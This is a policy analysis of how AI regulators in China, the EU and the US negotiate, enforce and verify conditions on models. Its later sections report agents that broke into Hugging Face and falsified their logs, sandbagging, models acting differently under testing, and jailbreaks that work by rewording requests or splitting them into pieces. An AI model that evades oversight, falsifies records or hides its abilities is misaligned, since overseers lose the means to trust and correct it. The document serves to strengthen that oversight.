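The regulator may not have caused the whole delay. Apple rebuilt the system on different models while it waited, and had to develop a separate version for China. Officials may also have needed time to work out how to examine models that run on a phone. The July notice covered seven such services, and the standard has only had specific requirements for them since November 2025.

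Other facts suggest that politics played a part. Chinese phone makers had built AI features into their products well before Apple could, although they may have relied on earlier filings for other models. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, travelled to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, and approval came two months later. This timing is consistent with the Financial Times' account but does not prove it.

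Apple's 17-month wait was probably a de facto refusal for at least part of that time. It is impossible to say which part, because the CAC published neither its objections nor a deadline. In the other fields where a regulator can pause a review deadline, Apple could at least have shown whether it or the regulator had to act next.

### A filing or a licence

Specialists disagree on what to call the regime. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls it a licensing regime. Digital Policy Alert classifies it as a business registration requirement.

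By treating approval as a filing, the CAC can keep a service off the market without the deadline and written reasons that a licence would require. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, an authority normally has 20 working days to decide on a licence, with a possible extension of ten, not counting time spent on testing. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. The same law prevents ministries from creating licences through their own rules, such as the Interim Measures, whose text requires only a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

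Other scholars think the rules are less strict in practice than they look. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Chinese authorities enforce them leniently because they want the industry to grow. In its introduction to the standard, CSET also doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

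These views can be reconciled because the regime works differently once a company has entered the market. For a company waiting to enter, the procedure works like a licence, as Apple found. After entry, the company mostly tests its own updates, and the regime is closer to self-regulation with occasional enforcement campaigns. The rapid growth in filings supports Zhang's point that the government does not want to hold the industry back.

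### Why companies correct their models

The regime's main achievement is making intervention routine. Officials can send an application back without a public confrontation, and the company loses time rather than its whole investment. Companies also do much of the compliance work before they apply, because they know most of the thresholds in advance. They build the question banks, filter the training data and retrain the model until it passes their own tests.

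Requests for correction work only with a credible veto behind them, and nobody in the Chinese industry doubts that the CAC has one. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. A developer that receives a request from the CAC has little reason to test whether the agency will follow through. European and American regulators could copy the procedure, but they would not get the same compliance if developers expected them to give in.

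The record also contains little about the risks that concern regulators of frontier models. The standard lists 31 risks without naming cyberattacks or biological weapons, though broad entries such as endangering national security could cover some answers about them. Its tests measure only what a model will write, and it does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The World Internet Conference report, written largely at Chinese institutions, recommends such tests before deployment, against thresholds fixed in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

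### The draft export controls of 2026

Filing covers services for the public in mainland China, so it does little to control a model whose weights people abroad can download. On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed to fill this gap with export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 technologies to the national control list, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, it would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for 26.

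The draft would ban exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) reported the proposal the day it appeared, and the consultation closed on 15 November.

The licence requirement, aimed at "world-leading" models, would apply to the weights and source code of models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. A model would also need at least 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are already large enough. The ranking test is less predictable, because a competitor's release could push a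 smaller model out of the top ten and so out of the controls.

The draft is less strict on open models than these thresholds suggest. It would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain and simplify procedures for other open-source exports, for example through automatic licences. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains that the draft also distinguishes between transferring a model abroad and letting foreign customers use it as a service. A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling access from its own servers.

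One part of the plan took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers already in progress. This is in effect an evidence request to a whole industry. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that the government wants better data on exports before it decides what to license.

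Developers have begun to respond to concern about cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its main Qwen model without publishing the weights. DeepSeek's December release policy suggests a similar response.

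The draft is probably only part of the explanation. In August, two months before the proposal, Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Developers also had direct evidence of misuse. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm.

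It is also uncertain how much protection the changes provide. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material from the training data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method could eliminate the risk. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model on the removed material. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights avoids this problem but deprives researchers and smaller companies of a model they could have adapted.

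## Negotiated commitments and consent orders

A regulator can agree on a remedy with the company instead of designing one itself. In Europe, a company under investigation can offer commitments. In the United States, it can negotiate a consent order, usually after the agency has drafted a complaint. Either way, the case ends without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

### Why both sides settle, and what they lose

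By settling, the authority avoids having to prove an infringement and then defend its decision in court, possibly for years. The company avoids a finding that could bring a fine and help customers sue for damages. After one settlement with TikTok, a senior European official told Agence Europe that the aim was "not to impose fines at all costs but to see platforms comply".

How much a company offers depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail, so a regulator that developers do not fear will get weak commitments. Suppose a developer faces a possible fine of €300 million, puts the chance of it at 60% and expects to spend €20 million on lawyers. Fighting the case would cost it €200 million on average (0.6 × 300 + 20), leaving aside its reputation and any changes the authority might order, so it should accept commitments that cost less than that. If it thinks the authority will probably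 give up and puts the chance of a fine at only 10%, it should offer commitments that cost no more than €50 million.

Settling can also reduce the risk sooner. If a model will be in wide use for 18 months, commitments that halve its risk after four months prevent the equivalent of seven months of risk, while an order that removes the whole risk after 15 months prevents three.

When an authority settles a case, it gives up the chance to set a precedent. Other developers do not learn whether the conduct was unlawful, and the public gets a shorter account of what went wrong. Victims can also lose a finding they could rely on in court. In EU competition law, national courts may not contradict a Commission finding of infringement, but a commitment decision contains no such finding.

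The authority may also accept commitments too weak to fix the problem, although it sometimes gets more than it could have ordered. The diamond company De Beers promised the Commission it would stop buying rough diamonds from its Russian competitor Alrosa. Alrosa objected that this was disproportionate, but in 2010 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision to accept the commitment. It reasoned that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could impose.

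Negotiations can take years and still fail. The Commission opened its case on Google's shopping search in 2010, considered several rounds of commitments and abandoned them in 2014. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

### The EU route for AI models

Christoph compares the AI Act's procedure to the one in competition law. It has up to four steps:

1. **Structured dialogue.** Under Article 93(2), the AI Office may open talks with a developer before the Commission requests any measure.
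2. **Offer.** During the talks, the developer of a systemic-risk model may offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk in the EU.
3. **Decision.** Under Article 93(3), the Commission may make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.
4. **Reopening.** If the Commission had opened proceedings that could lead to a fine and then closed them, Article 6(2) of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 allows it to reopen them. The grounds include ineffective measures, broken commitments, incomplete or misleading information behind the decision to close, and a significant change in the risk.

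Article 93(3) covers only commitments to mitigate systemic risk, so a developer cannot use it to settle a case over an inadequate copyright policy. An offer to withdraw a model may also fall outside it, since the European Commission's text of Article 93 lists withdrawal separately from mitigation. A promise to switch off one dangerous function would probably qualify.

Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission orders mitigations, but does not expressly require one before a structured dialogue. The Commission could therefore secure a filter or an identity check months earlier by accepting a developer's offer. It would then rely largely on the developer's account of the risk, so the power to reopen a case over misleading information is especially important.

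The consequences for a developer that breaks a commitment are less clear. Article 101 allows fines for failing to carry out a requested measure, but it does not list breaking a commitment as an offence. It mentions commitments only as something the Commission must take into account when setting a fine. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly provides fines for breaking a binding commitment.

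The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure, and a phrase in Article 6(2) supports this reading. But an implementing regulation cannot add offences to the Act. If the argument failed, the Commission would have to prove that the developer had broken one of its ordinary duties, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks, which the settlement was supposed to make unnecessary. In any case, before imposing a fine it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

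A developer cannot avoid a fine by prolonging talks with the Commission. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

Article 93 gives outsiders no guaranteed chance to comment on an offer before the Commission accepts it. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the offer and allow at least a month for comments. Without a similar step, independent researchers may see a weak safeguard only after the Commission has accepted it.

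The Commission had not announced any decision under Article 93(3) by early December 2026. Uuk reports that three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders in November to follow the Commission's information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has already negotiated with AI developers over data protection. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and seven others have changed their practices or agreed to do so. These commitments appear to be voluntary, although data protection law binds the companies anyway. X and its AI company, xAI, are not among the ten, and the regulator is investigating them instead.

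### Precedents under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission also runs a similar commitments procedure under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It first used the procedure against TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos and inviting friends, which the Commission feared could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch.

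On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite rewards programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. The company then promised to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get around the promise, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The Commission made both commitments binding on 5 August.

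AliExpress, the online marketplace, made a much longer list of promises in June 2025. They include checking sellers' identities more thoroughly, labelling all advertisements and giving researchers access to public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). The commitments last five years. An independent monitoring trustee reports to the Commission after the initial phase, after the first and second years, and whenever it finds an anomaly.

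Two more settlements followed. In December 2025 TikTok promised to show the full content of advertisements in its public archive and to update the archive faster. Bundesnetzagentur (2025), the German regulator, says each promise has its own deadline of at most 12 months. Meta settled on 30 November 2026, when the Commission gave it four months to simplify how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will need two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

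The table compares these settlements with the three cases that ended in fines. Most dates come from the European Commission's list of its DSA proceedings, and Meta's settlement date comes from the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---:|
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | Commitments, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
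| AliExpress, first part | 14 March 2024 | Commitments, 18 June 2025 | 461 |
| TikTok, advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | Commitments, 5 December 2025 | 655 |
| Meta, reporting and complaints | 30 April 2024 | Commitments, 30 November 2026 | 944 |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 574 |
| X | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 718 |
| AliExpress, second part | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 858 |

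Excluding TikTok Lite, the settlements took 687 days on average, only a month less than the 717 for the fines. The TikTok Lite case probably went faster because the Commission had threatened to suspend a programme that was only weeks old and that TikTok could give up without changing its main app.

A fine alone does not repair the service. The Commission fined X and accepted its plan for correcting the breaches 222 days later. X then had another six months to carry out the plan. Pala (2026) reports in *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* that the board of national regulators had found X's original plan "overall inadequate". The accepted version includes an independent audit.

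AliExpress is the closest comparison, because both parts of its case began on the same day. The Commission obtained commitments on the first part 13 months before it fined the company over the second. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) reports that the company plans to appeal against the fine, partly because it thinks the Commission ignored its voluntary improvements.

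The Commission also settled the easier issues with AliExpress, which were labels and complaint forms, but fined the company for failing to assess and reduce the sale of illegal products. Meta likewise settled over its reporting tools, while investigations into misleading advertisements and disinformation continue. A Commission spokesperson explained in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* that platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the other cases.

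An AI developer may agree fairly quickly to log risky conversations or check customers' identities. It will probably resist longer if the dispute is over whether the model is too dangerous to offer at all.

### Facebook and Twitter under consent orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Under a consent order, the company accepts specific duties, often for 20 years and without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC publishes the agreement for comment before making it final. After that, each violation of the order can cost the company more than $50,000.

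The FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it or making it public. The FTC's order, finalised in August 2012, required Facebook to obtain users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo an independent privacy assessment every two years.

In 2018 it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The settlement also required Facebook to have a privacy committee on its board and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to personally certify compliance at regular intervals.

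Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement with Facebook. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it protected executives and released the company from claims the FTC had not examined. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with the new order either, but the company disputed this.

Twitter's first order, in March 2011, followed two incidents in which hackers gained administrative control of the service. The order barred the company from misleading users about how it protected their private information. From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also used them to target advertisements. The company paid $150 million in 2022 over this practice.

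Both companies broke their orders within a few years, so the threat of a penalty did not deter them enough. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Twitter's fine was roughly $1 for each of the more than 140 million users affected. If better targeting earned Twitter more than that per user over the six years, breaking the order was profitable even after the fine. Penalties deter a company even less when it doubts it will be caught.

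These two cases cannot show how often consent orders fail, because companies that obey them rarely make the news. The original orders were also useful after the breaches, since the FTC would have struggled to impose such penalties without them. But an AI regulator should not assume that a company will keep a promise just because it is legally binding.

### Orders to stop using or delete an AI model

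The FTC has also used settlements to make companies delete AI systems. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used some of its customers' photos to develop facial recognition. According to the FTC, it misled users about when facial recognition was switched on and kept photos after people had deactivated their accounts. The order, finalized in May 2021, required the company to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

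Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. In December 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. The FTC also said Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data security order.

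Deleting a model removes what the company gained from the violation, even if the agency cannot fine it. An agency would find it much harder to demand deletion from a frontier developer. Everalbum lost a product of modest value, while a leading AI company might have built its whole business on the model. The threat of deletion would then be as doubtful as the threat to refuse a flagship model.

A regulator can also set aside a consent order when government policy changes. In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order barring Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the agency to review such orders.

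### What merger remedies can teach

Competition authorities have studied negotiated remedies more systematically than anyone else. When a merger threatens competition, the companies may offer a structural remedy, which changes who owns what, usually by selling a business to a competitor. With a behavioural remedy, they keep the business but promise to run it in a certain way, for example by giving competitors access to a network.

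Three official studies looked at how such remedies turned out: the FTC's *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (1999), the European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* (2005) and the FTC's *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017).

| Study | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1999 | 37 sales under 35 orders | 28 succeeded (76%): 19 of 22 sales of whole businesses and 9 of 15 sales of selected assets |
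| European Commission, 2005 | 96 remedies in 40 decisions | Of those it rated, 57% were effective, 24% partly effective, 7% ineffective and 12% unclear |
| FTC, 2017 | 89 orders, 50 of them studied in detail | More than 80% of the 50 succeeded, including every sale of a whole business; sales of selected assets succeeded about 70% of the time |

Sales of complete businesses did best in both American studies. There is much less evidence on behavioural remedies. In the 2017 study, remedies succeeded in all four mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain, but four cases are too few to establish a success rate. The European study found that promises to give competitors access had worked in only a limited number of cases. Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) found larger price rises after behavioural remedies than after sales. Two FTC economists, Vita and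 Osinski, criticised his sample as too small to support conclusions about policy.

Most AI commitments are behavioural. The developer promises to maintain filters, vet customers or report incidents, but it keeps the model and usually still has a commercial reason to do as little as possible. The merger studies therefore give little reason to expect 80% of these commitments to succeed. They also measured whether competition survived, which may be easier to observe than whether a safeguard prevented an attack.

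TikTok's withdrawal of its rewards programme and Everalbum's deletion of its models are closer to structural remedies, since each required a single step. Selling a business still has an important advantage over both, because the buyer wants the business to succeed and will complain if the seller obstructs it. Nobody has that incentive when a model is deleted. The developer could also train another model, so a promise to delete one should include a promise not to replace it, just as TikTok promised not to replace its rewards programme.

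### How to judge an offer

The regulator should first ask whether the promised measure would resolve its original concern if the company kept the promise perfectly. Monthly incident reports, for example, do little about a model that helps people attack hospitals. If the measure would resolve the concern, the regulator can then check the wording much as it would when writing a condition. The table applies five tests to two invented offers from a developer whose model is good at cyberattacks.

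| Test | Weak offer | Stronger offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | "We will strengthen our safeguards" | The developer verifies the identity of every customer who uses the programming tools |
| **Dated** | "As soon as practicable" | From 1 March 2027, for two years |
| **Monitored** | The developer reviews its own progress | An auditor approved by the regulator checks 500 randomly chosen accounts every three months |
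| **Published** | A press release | The full text and the audit results, without details that would help attackers |
| **Stated penalty** | "We will discuss any shortfall" | If more than five accounts fail the check, the developer admits no new customers to the tools until it passes again |

The European precedents do well on some of these tests. Meta's promise of two clicks is specific enough to leave little room for dispute. TikTok's advertising commitments run for five years, and the Commission published them in the EU's Official Journal, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

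AliExpress's promise of "more robust" seller checks is vaguer. CADE's *AliExpress agrees to binding EU rules on data and transparency* reports experts' concern that internal monitoring may not be enough without measurable benchmarks and external verification. The trustee provides some external verification but has no agreed numerical benchmark for judging the checks. Outside monitoring is essential because an authority can easily miss a breach, as the Commission did when Microsoft broke a commitment about web browsers.

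For AI models in the EU, the penalty needs the most attention because Article 101 leaves the fine for a broken commitment uncertain. The Commission cannot create a new fine by agreement, but it can ask the developer to accept an automatic limit on the service, like the one in the last row. Judging by the Alrosa case, this commitment could probably go beyond what the Commission might have ordered. A freeze on new customers would start costing the developer money at once, while a fine might take two years.

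## Checking that conditions are kept

In December 2009 the European Commission bound Microsoft to its promise to show Windows users in Europe a screen for choosing a web browser. From May 2011, an updated version of Windows 7 left the screen out, and Microsoft did not restore it until July 2012. About 15 million users did not see the screen during those 14 months.

Anyone with an affected computer could have noticed the breach, but the Commission had left Microsoft to report on its own compliance. Microsoft indicated in December 2011 that it was complying, and later blamed the breach on a technical error. Mozilla, which makes the competing browser Firefox, afterwards estimated that it had lost six to nine million downloads, so its download figures might have exposed the breach much sooner. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about 1% of its annual revenue. This was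 the first time the Commission had fined a company for breaking a binding commitment.

An AI developer's breach of a condition can be harder to spot, because a chatbot's user cannot see whether a filter checked the answer, which version of the model wrote it, or whether anyone at the company looks at the logs.

### What an outsider can check

The table starts with the conditions easiest for an outsider to check and ends with those only people inside the company can check.

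| Condition | Evidence needed | Who can get it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published documents:** the developer publishes a safety report | The report itself | Anyone | The report may not support its own conclusions |
| **Access limits:** only verified customers may use a function | Attempts to sign up with false details, and a random sample of accounts | Anyone can try to sign up; only the developer and its auditors see the accounts | A verified customer may resell or share access |
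| **Refusal rates:** the model refuses a class of requests | A large set of test requests that the developer has not seen | Any customer whose contract allows testing, or a laboratory working for the regulator | The tests may miss the wording that attackers use |
| **Identity of the served model:** customers get the version that the regulator approved | A comparison with a reference copy, a signed report from the hardware or a cryptographic proof | Customers can compare answers; the stronger methods need the developer's help | The developer may replace the model for only some requests |
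| **Monitoring of misuse:** the developer detects and stops abuse | Logs, alerts and records of what staff did about them | The developer, and auditors who can read the logs | A low number of incidents may mean poor detection |
| **Internal use:** the developer controls how staff and AI agents use unreleased models | Records of training runs, agents' actions and staff decisions | People working inside the company | The records omit whatever the monitors missed |
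| **Security of weights:** nobody can steal the model | Trial break-ins, access records and inspections of buildings and computers | Security specialists whom the developer lets in | A foreign intelligence service may succeed where hired testers failed, and leave no trace |

A condition can be easy to check and still achieve little. If a regulator had required only that Anthropic publish its February 2026 risk report, anyone could have confirmed that Anthropic fully complied. But METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined the report's section on AI's contribution to AI research and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR thought that a survey about the use of the model provided little evidence on the overall level of risk, because of the sample size and the way Anthropic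 had framed the questions.

A regulator can check how well a developer detects misuse by hiring people to misuse the model and counting how many the developer catches. Suppose the regulator plants 100 cases and the developer finds 60. If the developer also reports 30 real incidents, the true number is probably nearer 50. This estimate is reliable only if the planted cases are about as hard to find as the real ones, and professional criminals may hide better than hired testers.

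Internal use is difficult to check, even for the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. The agents had also falsified their activity logs, so an auditor who relied on them would have been working from bad evidence.

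### Testing a claim that a safeguard blocks 99% of requests

Suppose a condition requires a safeguard to block at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If the safeguard blocks all of n requests drawn at random from that class, the tester can rule out a leak rate of 1% or more, with 95% confidence, once 0.99ⁿ is no higher than 0.05. This is the same calculation as for a first stage without incidents, and it requires 299 independent tests. Allowing one request to get through raises the number of tests to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance, because a developer that could keep testing until the figures looked good would pass too often.

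Allowing some failures is fairer to a developer whose safeguard is better than the condition requires. A safeguard that lets through only 0.5% of requests has just a 22% chance of blocking 299 in a row, so it would usually fail a test that allowed no failures. The cyber condition drafted earlier, which permits five successful attacks in 1,000 attempts, makes that less likely and is nearly as strict. At the same 95% confidence, a model that only just passes it could have a true leak rate as high as about 1.05%.

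Repeated attempts are as much of a problem here as for the cyber condition. If 1% of requests get through, a user's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th try and reaches 95% at the 299th.

| Share of requests that get through | Tests without a failure needed to rule it out | Tries that give a user an even chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 14 |
| 1% | 299 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 693 |

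A developer can therefore truthfully claim to block 99% of requests while a patient user gets what he wants in an afternoon.

Both calculations assume that every request has the same chance of getting through, whatever happened to earlier ones. That assumption fails when people read the refusals, change the wording and split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Once somebody finds a successful method, it may work nearly every time, and others can copy it. For those users the leak rate might be 90%, even though the safeguard still blocks 99% of requests drawn at random.

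Testers can make a similar mistake if their requests are too alike. If a laboratory writes ten requests and makes 30 small variations of each, it has 300 tests but perhaps only ten independent ones. Ten tests without a leak rule out only leak rates above about 26%. The number of hours hired specialists need to break the safeguard is a better measure of how well it resists determined attackers.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might refuse requests more carefully under examination than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging". Testers can make their requests look more like ordinary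 traffic, or read the model's internal reasoning where the developer lets them. Neither method is certain to work, so a test that finds no problems is still weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests.

### Checking which model answers

Even a good test covers only the model that the laboratory tested. The developer, or a company that resells access, may later serve a different model, such as an updated version, a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores its weights in fewer bits and costs less to run. A change made to save money can also weaken a safeguard, even if nobody intends to deceive the regulator.

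The simplest check is to send the same prompts repeatedly to the public service and to a trusted copy of the approved model, then test whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing*, presented in 2025. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77% across different kinds of alteration. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

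This works for Llama because anyone can download a reference copy. With a closed model, the regulator would have to either collect reference answers at approval or require the developer to keep a copy available. The method also has trouble with small or occasional changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on text were unreliable at detecting quantised models and providers that replaced the model for a random share of requests.

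An auditor with access to the weights can check more reliably which model the developer is running. Language models normally choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. If the developer discloses the random seed, the number that fixes those choices, the auditor can repeat the calculation, and nearly all the tokens should match if the model is the same. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues distinguished almost perfectly between the original model and a copy compressed to four bits, using no more than 300 tokens of output. But their method requires the developer to hand over the seed and a model the auditor can run.

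Attested hardware lets a checker confirm which model is running without receiving the weights. A protected part of the processor measures the software and model that the computer has loaded, then signs a report with a secret key. The checker compares the measurement with that of the approved model. Benchmarks on Nvidia's H100 chips have found slowdowns of less than 10% for typical requests. But the checker has to trust the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and so allow someone to forge the reports. It requires less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has.

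A cryptographic proof does not depend on trusting the machine. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with outside academics. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds another possible use, which is to help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. It works in three steps:

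1. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
2. It attaches to an answer a proof that the committed model produced it.
3. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 chip handled about 110 tokens a second. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Preparing the model took 39 minutes, and one preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to an Anthropic figure relayed by Infobae. At its reported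 speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds for the same number of tokens, although the two systems may have run on different hardware.

Generating the proofs still took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. A regulator could reduce the computing needed by asking for proofs on only a random sample of requests. If the developer had to prove one request in 1,000, the extra computing would be about 7% to 9% of its normal load. If the developer had replaced the model for 1% of requests, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as before. This works only if the developer sends each answer before it learns which requests the regulator will check.

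FlashProve is not ready for that job. It handles only 1,024 tokens of context, far less than a real conversation, and it proves the output of a special version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and picks its words in a fixed way. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers scored 192 normally produced replies against this version, none matched its first choice of token at every position. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, or the regulator would have to accept a looser check.

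Proof that the approved model wrote an answer also doesn't show that the safeguards around the model were in place. The filter that should have blocked the answer may have been switched off, so the regulator would have to test the filter separately.

### Monitors, auditors and embedded evaluators

Checking conditions on monitoring, internal use and the security of weights requires someone to look inside the company. A monitor follows one set of promises over time, as AliExpress's trustee does for the European Commission. An auditor visits periodically to compare the company's records with its promises. An embedded evaluator works at the company alongside its staff and can follow a model during training.

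On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

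The two companies soon had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that findings would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Three days later, Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have softened.

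METR started work inside Anthropic in October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares four of the arrangements. The terms at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms at OpenAI come from the evaluators' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

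| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
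| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff they may speak to | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo may explain how these limit its conclusions |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside the company |

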